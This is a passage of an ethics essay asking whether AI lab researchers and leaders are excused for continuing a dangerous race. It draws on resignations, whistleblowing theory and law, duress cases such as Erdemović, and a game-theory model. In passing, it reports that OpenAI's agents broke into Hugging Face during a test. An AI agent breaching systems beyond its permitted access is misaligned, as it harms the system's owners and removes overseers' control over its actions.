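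He was more careful when he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thought the race itself was irresponsible. The Straits Times suggests that he did, reporting that he called Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed no company could safely build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He had also become afraid of the models he would soon help train, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who had left the labs.

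Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. Nobody has published the value of what he gave up. He was not risking poverty, because he still had shares in OpenAI, but he had no promise of work in AI because he was leaving the industry. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP, and two senior colleagues publicly backed much of what he wrote. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning and introduced a bill that month to suspend AI development. Four days after the post, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down. Altman then said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety concerns as the main reason.

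It is much harder to say what Coxon caused. Sanders already wanted regulation, the July break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed people inside and outside the labs, and Amodei is unlikely to have formed his views in four days. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credits Coxon with delaying OpenAI's share sale but says the company may have planned the delay anyway. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says public attention surged after his post and the chief executives' statements added to it. There is no sign that losing one pretraining researcher slowed Anthropic's training, and the company's share sale went ahead.

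### David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh

Two people who had held more senior posts than Coxon later explained their own departures. One of them, David Robinson, spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports on twelve major launches. He resigned around the start of October and has given no figure for what he lost. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted at length in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted labs to run like airports, with several layers of protection against human error. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back releases when it needs to. Joshua Achiam, who works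 at OpenAI, said the core of Robinson's criticism was correct.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August after nearly two years, where he had come to lead a team that built internal research tools. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he explains that he was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He still thinks its leaders are sincere, but he argues that people who believe their own lab is the most likely to do good find it easy to justify compromises that keep it ahead. He published the letter in November, and it has had no visible effect on the company so far.

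These resignations give the labs' critics examples of people who refused. They don't show how common such firmness is, because people who stay, or who leave without explaining themselves, get little attention. They are also evidence about researchers rather than lab leaders, since none of these people ran a company and a founder who resigned would give up far more control.

### The case for staying

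Suppose a researcher called Maya tests new models for dangerous abilities. She is thinking of leaving her lab because she believes it is moving too fast. A friend tells her to stay. He says that a model's safety depends largely on small decisions that outsiders never see, such as which tests to run, how to interpret an odd result and what to put in the report. He adds that executives listen more readily to a colleague who understands the system than to an outside protester, and that Maya can study the most capable models only inside the labs that have them. If she leaves, her replacement may pass a model that she would have failed. If every worried employee leaves, the lab will continue without anyone inside to object.

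There is good evidence for part of this. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, describes the drafting of the company's framework for sorting models by danger, in which "Critical" was the highest level. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be Critical, and a senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release models at the two highest levels unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it.

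The same episode supports the friend's warning about who remains. By the time Saunders wrote, many or all of those who had spoken up in that discussion had left. The commitment may have survived, but most of the people who had fought for it were gone when OpenAI next had to decide what it meant.

Staff who stay can also act together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) describes the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer as partly a response to such growing concern, though the security failures alone would have been enough reason for both companies to pause.

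On the other side, worried people already hold many of the senior posts. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior its employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. If he is right, departures have not left the company to people who don't care, but the concern of its senior staff has not kept it out of the race either. The friend could reply that Anthropic would have raced harder without them, though nobody can test that.

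Whether Maya should resign also depends on her job. If she is good at finding dangers, the lab loses a safeguard when she leaves. Coxon's work made models more capable, so if he had stayed, he would have been helping to build what he feared. Someone in that position needs a great deal of influence over other decisions to make up for the work itself.

### When staying becomes an alibi

Maya's friend says that staying is right, which is a justification. If her influence is imaginary, the justification fails, and she may be left with the excuse that she was afraid of harming her career, the kind of loss courts have expected people to bear. So she has reason to find out whether her influence is real.

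She could start by naming a decision that went differently because of her. It should be one where the lab gave something up, such as an earlier launch date, since a company loses little by accepting a better-worded report. It should also be one where her likely replacement would have let the original plan go ahead. Being listened to is not enough. According to 不懂经, former employees described leaders who listened attentively, promised to change and then did nothing.

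Saunders lists signs that a person can no longer live up to their own principles inside an organisation:

- leaders keep important information from them;
- they find themselves cut off from power;
- bad decisions go uncorrected;
- they don't trust the people in charge, and nobody can hold those people to account;
- nobody seriously considers alternatives.

Saunders thinks the safest default is then "to just leave". That may be too hasty, because most large organisations sometimes show one or two of these signs, and if careful people always leave at this point, they will leave when their lab most needs someone to object. But Saunders is proposing only a default, and a default is useful because people inside a lab are poorly placed to judge how much good they do there. According to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), Zarkesh says he realised only after leaving how far the company's outlook had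 shaped his judgement. His colleagues were clever and well-meaning and shared his biases, which made the biases harder to see.

A person can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them resign. Saunders wants anyone who joins a race to write down the conditions that would make them stop. He means companies, but the advice also works for a single employee. Rotblat had joined because of the German bomb and left when there turned out not to be one. Turner took his objections to DeepMind's leaders and left when their response did not satisfy him. If Maya has told a friend outside the lab that she will resign if it releases a model that failed her tests, the friend can hold her to it.

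A lab leader's influence has become an excuse for staying if nothing that could happen would make her leave. Before each launch, she says she must stay to influence the next one, and if the lab ignores her warnings, she takes this as proof of how badly it needs her. Since she would conclude that she should stay whether or not the lab listened, her argument no longer depends on her having any influence.

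People who stay for influence should also be willing to use it. A threat to resign can achieve more than a resignation, but only if the lab believes it. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates the appeal to lab researchers that ended Coxon's thread. Instead of simply telling them to resign, he asked whether they would really want to start training a superintelligent model without understanding its mind. He also asked whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

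### Who can afford to leave

George had no other job and a family in difficulty. An experienced AI researcher who resigns can usually find well-paid work within weeks, as Leike did. A researcher with that option is under very little pressure to stay, so it is much harder to excuse her for carrying on with work she thinks is wrong.

Leike moved to another leading lab, though, and someone who objects to the whole race can't solve the problem by changing employers. Coxon had to leave the field. An engineer who does the same may earn a fraction of her old pay at an ordinary software company, and a specialist in training huge models may find no other use for what she does best. But high pay and specialized work are luxuries, and a person of reasonable firmness can live on an ordinary engineer's salary, as most engineers do.

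Leaving is much harder for some people, and not only for those on work visas. An employee with a sick child may depend on the lab's health insurance. A recent graduate may have no savings, no reputation, and debts that she could pay off with the shares she would get by staying two more months. Her parents may live on the money she sends home. These circumstances are much closer to George's. Many people in this position are also junior, so they contribute little to the danger.

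Others can leave more easily than they admit. A senior researcher who has already sold some of her shares could retire. A founder with a billion dollars can't claim he needs a job. But he would lose control of the company he built, and he might hate that more than poverty.

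## Going public

Toscano thought about calling the police but never did. An employee who fears what her lab is about to build has a similar choice, because she can warn people outside the company whether she stays or resigns. Some ways of doing this are much riskier than others.

She could say in her own name that she thinks the work is dangerous, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Doing so reveals no secrets. But most American employers can dismiss a worker for almost any reason, so she may lose her job if she speaks before resigning. Signing a joint letter is safer, because a company can dismiss one critic more easily than several hundred.

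She could also report privately to a regulator. The law protects this option best, though her managers may guess who made the report. Or she could give a journalist confidential facts, such as test results or a training schedule. The public would learn much more from these than from her opinion, but the lab could sue her for breaking her contract or revealing trade secrets, and the facts might help a rival or a hacker.

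### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George set out when employees may blow the whistle and when they must. He was writing partly about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire if another car hit it from behind. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* describes his conditions as the standard framework in business ethics. In the usual version, an employee may go public if:

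- the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public or to its workers;
- she has told her immediate superior about the danger;
- her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if possible.

She has a duty to go public only if, in addition:

- she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
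- she has good reason to think that speaking out will bring about the necessary change, and that this is worth the risk to her.

Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* instead treats all five as conditions of permission. This rule is much stricter, because it would never permit an employee without documents to blow the whistle. Some caution is reasonable, since TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* points out that unjustified whistleblowing can harm a company.

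Suppose Maya, the researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, learns that her lab will start training a much more capable model in six weeks. She believes the lab's safeguards won't contain it. De George wrote about harm that a company "will do", whereas Maya can only estimate its probability. But even a few per cent chance that many people will die is serious enough to meet his condition. She also can't safely wait until the lab releases the model, because a model can do harm before then, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

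Maya has to tell her manager first. If he dismisses her concern, she should go to the lab's safety officer and then the board. Six weeks may not be long enough for this, and a lab could use up the time by promising to look into her concern. So the rule is fair only if she may skip any step that would end after training begins.

Once she has done what she can inside the lab, she may speak publicly, but it is less clear that she has to. She might have test results from the last model and a list of missing safeguards, but an impartial expert could study both and still disagree with her about a model that doesn't exist yet. She would also need good reason to think a warning would stop or delay the training. Coxon's warning reached a huge audience, but its effect is still unclear.

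On De George's account, then, Maya is probably permitted to speak but not obliged to. Speaking would be supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. If that is right, she needs no excuse for staying silent, so nobody has to ask how firm she was. She would still need an excuse for helping with the training run if she thinks it is wrong.

In 1996, the philosopher Michael Davis made a leading criticism of the conditions. They rest on the idea, which Ethics Sage also describes, that people must prevent serious harm to others if they can do so with little sacrifice. Davis objected that whistleblowers usually sacrifice a lot and often fail to prevent the harm, so the theory would hardly ever require anyone to speak. He instead proposed a duty based on complicity, under which an employee must reveal serious wrongdoing if her work will otherwise contribute to it.

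If Maya's lab is going to cite her tests as a reason to go ahead, Davis's theory may well require her to speak, even if she is unlikely to succeed. But this theory has a gap too, because an accountant who came across the same plan would have no duty to mention it, even if one telephone call could prevent a disaster. Both theories are probably partly right. Davis's is more useful for judging people who say they acted under pressure, since they admit that they took part.

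De George's condition about success also has the awkward result that staff have a weaker duty to speak the more thoroughly their lab ignores them, because they have less reason to expect any change.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn

The exit terms that Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024 also barred departing employees from revealing that they had promised never to criticise OpenAI. After the news site Vox reported the terms that May, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI then removed the promise from its exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made a matching promise to them.

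Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage, and that the law gave Kokotajlo very little protection. Former employees who kept quiet before OpenAI backed down had more to lose than those who keep quiet now. They risked only money, which courts have not counted toward duress, but for some people it was most of what they owned. Those who stayed silent after OpenAI released them can't give the same explanation.

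In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that sweeping secrecy clauses kept them from speaking publicly about the risks. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they wanted protection from retaliation. They asked the companies to:

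- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request resembles De George's rule that employees should try internal routes first. The request went further than most laws, because it would have protected someone who gave confidential documents to a journalist.

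The letter revealed no secrets and described no particular model, so the signers had little reason to fear a lawsuit. Even so, six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Only one of the seven who gave their names still worked at the company he was writing about.

### Pacing the Frontier

Many more people signed the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Published on 28 July 2026, it called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools, including rules and institutions as well as technical tools, needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 people had signed. The total reached 1,224 by the next day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later passed 1,300.

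The signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

The letter is carefully worded and does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the signers want the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one ever becomes necessary. They also accept that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing down alone, which is the same plea the lab leaders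 make.

An employee needs little courage to sign a letter that her chief executive has also signed. Still, 267 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may dislike publicity, or may have signed before they knew what their employer thought. But many employees still seem to have seen some risk in putting their names to a very mild request.

Seventy people also left public comments, which let them speak candidly for themselves while keeping the safety of a joint letter. Some comments were much blunter than the letter. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming speed-up in AI progress to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people had to slow the race "to survive". His colleague Alex Zhao compared it to the Manhattan Project and warned that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

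### Private fear and public language

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was one of the senior colleagues who publicly backed Coxon in September, though he himself did not resign. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within ten years. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI much smarter than people.

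Hubinger's words "really" and "earnestly" suggest that he thought the public had not taken earlier warnings literally. That would be understandable for readers of "Pacing the Frontier", which begins with the statement that AI could make the future dramatically better but "that outcome is not guaranteed". This is vague enough to be signed both by someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that everyone will die and by someone who is only worried about a recession.

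Pachocki was more measured than Hubinger. Two days before Coxon's post, he wrote that no lab had solved the problems of alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His wording would still allow OpenAI to scale at full speed for a while, or indefinitely at slightly less than full speed. He also called it "absurd" to race ahead at all costs, which few people would dispute.

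People can use this kind of language without being timid. More than a thousand people had to agree to every sentence of the joint letter, and Pachocki may think that his lab has a little time left. But a speaker is not being candid if he tells colleagues that the danger is severe and tells the public only that it needs attention. Outsiders seldom hear both versions, so they should be slow to accuse anyone in particular. An employee, however, can notice when she would be embarrassed for the public to hear what she tells her colleagues.

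Executives can speak more plainly in public than their staff can. Amodei published his September essay calling for a slowdown without needing a manager's permission. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote in a personal essay that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". A junior engineer who posted the same sentence might have to explain it to several people at work.

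Speaking out carries risks for executives too. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and a careless remark by the head of a listed company can lead to a shareholder lawsuit. But these risks fall mostly on the company, which has lawyers and a great deal of money. An executive who makes his view of the danger sound vaguer than it is therefore has a much weaker excuse than a new employee who does the same.

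### Retaliation

Whistleblowers have good reason to expect trouble. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The figure relies on the employees' own accounts and covers only serious frauds that became public, so it probably exaggerates the danger of an ordinary complaint. It may be a fair guide for someone who accuses her lab of endangering the world.

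Retaliation is often less obvious than a dismissal. The University of Galway describes the case of Annie, a health worker who raised concerns about patients' safety. Her manager then said she had no confidence in Annie's work, and the employer moved Annie between posts nine times in six and a half years. Annie got a permanent post in 2018 and compensation in 2021 for the harm to her health. An AI lab could similarly keep paying a researcher but move her to work that nobody reads.

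It is also hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may keep quiet either way.

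Internal complaints can be risky too. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says the company had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security, but OpenAI denies that raising concerns led to his dismissal. If he was dismissed for raising them, an employee who follows De George's conditions may lose her job before she speaks in public.

### Legal protection in December 2026

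California has the most specific law in the United States on reporting dangers at AI companies. SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using contracts to stop them. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company who can investigate. An employee who sues over a punishment must show that her report contributed to it. The company must then produce strong evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report.

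The law has significant gaps. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes some of them to late amendments that narrowed who is eligible. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Maya tests models for dangerous abilities, so it should cover her. It probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who worked on making models more capable.

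To be protected, a report must also concern a risk that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, unless it is about a breach of SB 53 itself. Someone who had warned in advance about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have been protected. The executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January probably wouldn't have been either. The law does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

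New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section like California's, but the state's general labour law already protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger isn't illegal. That law also covers contractors and former employees. However, it protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, not to the press.

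Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Workers can report to the authorities without telling their employer first. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. They must report a breach of the law, but a reckless training run might count as one because the Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive works through the national laws of member states, so it is much less useful to a researcher in San Francisco.

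The United States still has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and contractors and give them six years to file a claim. Like New York's law, it uses the broad idea of a substantial and specific danger. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

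The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups signed a letter backing the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to get his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent. The bill was still pending on 5 November, and will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests it is unclear what the party will do about AI.

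State legislators have met resistance too. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers at AI companies a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

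Older laws cover part of the gap. A federal law lets people disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected breach of the law. Anthropic's employees may also have gained some protection when its shares began trading in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from punishing staff for reporting what they reasonably believe is a fraud on shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that it had a safeguard and Maya knew that it did not, she could probably use that law.

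### How protection changes what we can expect

New Jersey juries count a defendant's chance to seek official help only if it was realistic, and the same qualification is useful here. If Maya works in California and her evidence points to a catastrophe, she can report it to the attorney general with real legal protection. She might still lose friends at work or a promotion, but a person of reasonable firmness can bear that to prevent many deaths.

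Coxon's former colleagues in pretraining have less protection, and a contractor in a state without such a law may have almost none. It would be unfair to blame them for staying silent as much as we would blame Maya. We expect the same courage of them, but they face more danger in speaking. As legislators extend protection, we can fairly expect more people to speak, and fear excuses fewer of those who stay silent. But a law that fails to protect people in court doesn't justify expecting more of anyone, however strong it looks as written.

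Joint letters similarly reduce the risk by spreading it over many people. An employee who agreed with "Pacing the Frontier" could hardly say that she was too frightened to sign it, at least once her employer had endorsed it and while she could sign anonymously, so we can infer little about her firmness from her signature. The first few people to sign an unwelcome letter by name take most of the risk and make it easier for everyone who signs later.

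Executives can do more than anyone else to reduce the risk to others of going public. A chief executive can cancel agreements that forbid criticism, and promise in writing not to punish a researcher who reports a serious danger to a regulator. He can do both without slowing down training or waiting for his rivals. If he says that competition prevents him from stopping, he still can't blame it for his own contracts that keep staff from warning anyone.

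## How much firmness may fairly be demanded

A man who tells a small lie to save his life deserves very little blame. One who injures a stranger to keep his job deserves a great deal. Most people reach both judgments by comparing the harm someone did with what it would have cost him to refuse, and the same comparison gives an argument against lab leaders who plead competition:

1. The firmness we may demand of people rises with the harm that giving way would do to others, and falls with the cost of resisting.
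2. By the leaders' own account, their work risks a catastrophe.
3. Resisting would cost most of them money, standing and position, but would not endanger their lives, health or liberty.
4. A person of reasonable firmness would accept costs of that kind rather than help to risk a catastrophe.
5. So a leader who gives way to competition has no excuse.

The argument needs its fourth premise, which is easy to overlook because the first three seem to be enough. Without it, the argument shows only that we may ask more firmness of a lab leader than of Toscano, whom a gangster had threatened, and that might still be less firmness than it takes to stop.

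### Testing the premises

The law of duress supports the first premise, since juries in New Jersey weigh the seriousness of the crime along with the gravity of the threat. The premise concerns what we may fairly ask of a founder, and a greater danger to others gives him a better reason to act despite his fear of losing his company. This is true even though he may be just as afraid when his model endangers a billion people as when it endangers a thousand.

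It is less clear which harm to count. One lab adds to a danger that other labs are also creating, so a critic could judge its leader by the whole catastrophe or only by the part his lab adds. The added part better measures what refusing would achieve. But it can't be the only measure of blame, because then ten men who together beat a stranger to death could each escape blame by saying that the other nine would have killed him anyway.

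The chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction can hardly dispute the second premise. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Some critics think such warnings are advertising. If a leader exaggerated the danger to make his product sound powerful, the premise is false of him, but he has to answer for misleading the public. A leader could also point out that every driver puts strangers at some risk. We accept driving because the risk from each trip is tiny, most people benefit from the roads, and the law sets the terms. The comparison might hold if the chance of killing everybody were one in ten billion, but it doesn't hold at one in ten.

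The third premise is plainly true of founders and most executives, but less true of an employee who depends on her job for a visa or a child's medical care. Leaders may add that stopping would also hurt other people, since it could put thousands out of work and lose investors' money. These losses count, just as Toscano's fear for his wife counted. But the investors agreed to take a risk and most of the employees could find other jobs, whereas the people whom the model endangers did not agree to be put in danger.

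The fourth premise is the hardest to prove because it says that a certain amount of firmness is enough. Courts have seldom excused crimes committed for fear of losing a job or a business, and the Krupp judges refused to do so when the victims were forced labourers. Similarly, if a restaurant owner learns that his food is poisoning people, we expect him to close even if he goes bankrupt, and we would not call him a hero for it. Most lab leaders could bear their losses far more easily than he could.

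They would reply that the restaurant owner stops the poisoning when he closes. If the restaurant next door were ready to serve the same food to the same customers, closing might save nobody.

### Dražen Erdemović

A war crimes court considered a much more terrible version of this reply. On 16 July 1995, at Branjevo farm near Pilica in Bosnia, soldiers of the Bosnian Serb army shot about 1,200 unarmed Muslim men and boys. One of the soldiers, Dražen Erdemović, refused at first, but gave in when his superiors threatened to kill him, and shot about 70 people. If he had held out, the other soldiers would almost certainly have shot them anyway, and him as well.

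Erdemović pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which sentenced him to ten years in prison. On appeal, three of the five judges ruled that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people. Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah set out the majority's main reasoning in a joint opinion (ICTY, 1997).

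The two judges first looked for an existing rule and found none. Countries such as France and Germany generally allow duress as a defence to any crime. Britain and most countries with similar legal systems refuse it for murder, as do most American states. McDonald and Vohrah therefore decided on policy grounds. They wanted soldiers and commanders to know that nobody who killed the innocent could escape conviction by pleading duress.

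In the Italian case *Masetti*, a court acquitted a man who had organised the execution of two partisans on his commander's orders. The judges reasoned that the partisans would have died even if he had sacrificed himself. A Norwegian court, by contrast, denied the defence of duress to three policemen who had helped to execute a man condemned by a Nazi court, although it accepted their account that they would otherwise have been shot with him.

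McDonald and Vohrah rejected the reasoning in *Masetti* as utilitarian and rested their own view on an "absolute moral postulate" against killing the innocent. They also noticed that the *Masetti* reasoning has little to do with human weakness. They wrote that expecting a reasonable person to give up his own life, or his child's, is just as unrealistic when doing so would save the victims as when it would not.

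In Prosecutor v. Erdemović, Judges McDonald and Vohrah concluded that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. They thought the law may expect more fortitude of soldiers than of civilians, at least when the soldiers' own lives are at stake, because anyone who becomes a soldier must have foreseen that he might die violently. They quoted the Model Penal Code commentary on why it is hypocritical to demand more than judges could manage themselves. But they denied that their rule demanded heroism, since a court could reduce the sentence because of the threat, in some cases to nothing.

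Judge Antonio Cassese, who presided, argued in his dissent (ICTY 1997) that the law should rest on what society can reasonably expect of people and should not require "acts of martyrdom". He imagined a van driver who has unknowingly brought prisoners to their execution. To make him share their guilt and keep quiet, the soldiers tell him to shoot one of the prisoners or die himself. The prisoners will die whatever he does, and Cassese doubted that society could expect the driver to die with them.

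Cassese held that duress required a severe threat to life or limb, no adequate means of escape, a response proportionate to the threat, and a defendant who had not brought the situation on himself. A man who kills to save his own life would normally fail the proportionality requirement, because a judge can't say that one life is worth more than another. But he might meet it if the victims were very likely to die whatever he did. Cassese wanted a trial court to examine the evidence on whether they were, and warned that in some cases the answer would be too speculative.

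In *Duress, Demanding Heroism and Proportionality* (2008), Luis Chiesa, a professor of criminal law, defends Erdemović on different grounds. He argues that the majority asked whether a soldier under threat has a right to kill the innocent, which matters for a justification but not for an excuse. Chiesa would excuse a coerced person if the community finds their choice understandable enough. He accepts that an excuse is harder to establish the more victims there are, but thinks Erdemović should still have had one because refusing would have saved nobody.

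The appeal judges let Erdemović plead again because he had not properly understood his first plea. He admitted a violation of the laws of war, and the tribunal cut his sentence to five years.

Anyone who uses the standard of reasonable firmness has to agree with the dissent that it matters what a reasonable person would do. McDonald and Vohrah wrote that their rule did not depend on this, so they were not applying a firmness test. Cassese and Chiesa in effect applied one, and both thought it mattered that refusing would have been useless.

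### If one lab stops, another will carry on

The claim of replaceability, that a rival would build a similar model if a lab's leaders refused, does not by itself give them the same defence. Suppose that Erdemović's commanders had never threatened him, and had offered him a promotion for shooting prisoners whom the other soldiers would otherwise have shot. Refusing would still not have saved the prisoners, but nobody would excuse him for shooting them.

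Replaceability is therefore not an excuse by itself, but it can strengthen one that already rests on a serious threat, because it is harder to ask for a great sacrifice that will achieve nothing. A leader who is afraid of losing his company's lead is under more pressure than the man with the promotion, but much less than Erdemović. The other conditions in Cassese's dissent also count against the leader. Cassese thought that the lower a soldier's rank, the less real choice he was likely to have, and a chief executive holds the highest rank in his company. Cassese also denied the defence to anyone who had joined a unit knowing that it meant to commit crimes. A founder did more than join his lab, because he created it, although he may have hoped to run it more safely than he has.

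The facts are also less certain than they were at the farm. A lab leader can't know that a rival would build an equally dangerous model just as soon. If it took the rival six months longer, people would have six more months to find safeguards or pass a law. And each lab's progress is one of the main reasons its rivals hurry, whereas one soldier's shots did not make the others shoot.

Under Chiesa's test, whether a choice is understandable depends partly on what the public thinks. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. That figure gives leaders little reason to expect sympathy, though people can disapprove of a race and still sympathise with someone caught up in it.

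In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a mathematical model to try to explain why companies would race towards something they fear. In the model, companies compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Adding more companies makes all of them spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the danger grows. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each would be better off if nobody ever built AGI.

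In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explained why the leaders of AI labs carry on with the race. A catastrophe would hurt every company, including those that had stayed out, so each may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every company would lose 300. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100.

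| Position | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | | 0 |
| The company wins the race | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 | −60 |
| The company stays out and a rival builds AGI | −0.4 × 300 | −120 |

Two evenly matched companies would each expect −90, halfway between winning and losing. Both would rather nobody built AGI, but each prefers racing to watching the other win. *The Suicide Region*, by David Tan, applies a similar idea to the United States and China.

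The model helps lab leaders in one respect by showing that a company can sincerely fear AGI and still have a reason to build it, so a leader who does both is not necessarily lying. But the reason is self-interest, which explains the leader's behaviour without excusing it. Each company races to improve its own position, including at the expense of people who have no company and can't win anything.

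The model also weakens the claim that refusing is useless. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slowly can make the other companies slow down too. In the invented example, suppose that one company's withdrawal let its rival relax and take more care, cutting the chance of a catastrophe to 20 per cent. The company that withdrew would then expect −60, compared with −90 from racing. Real rivals might not react this way, and a leader may have good evidence that his would not, but he needs to have looked for that evidence before he says that stopping would change nothing.

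### Saints and heroes

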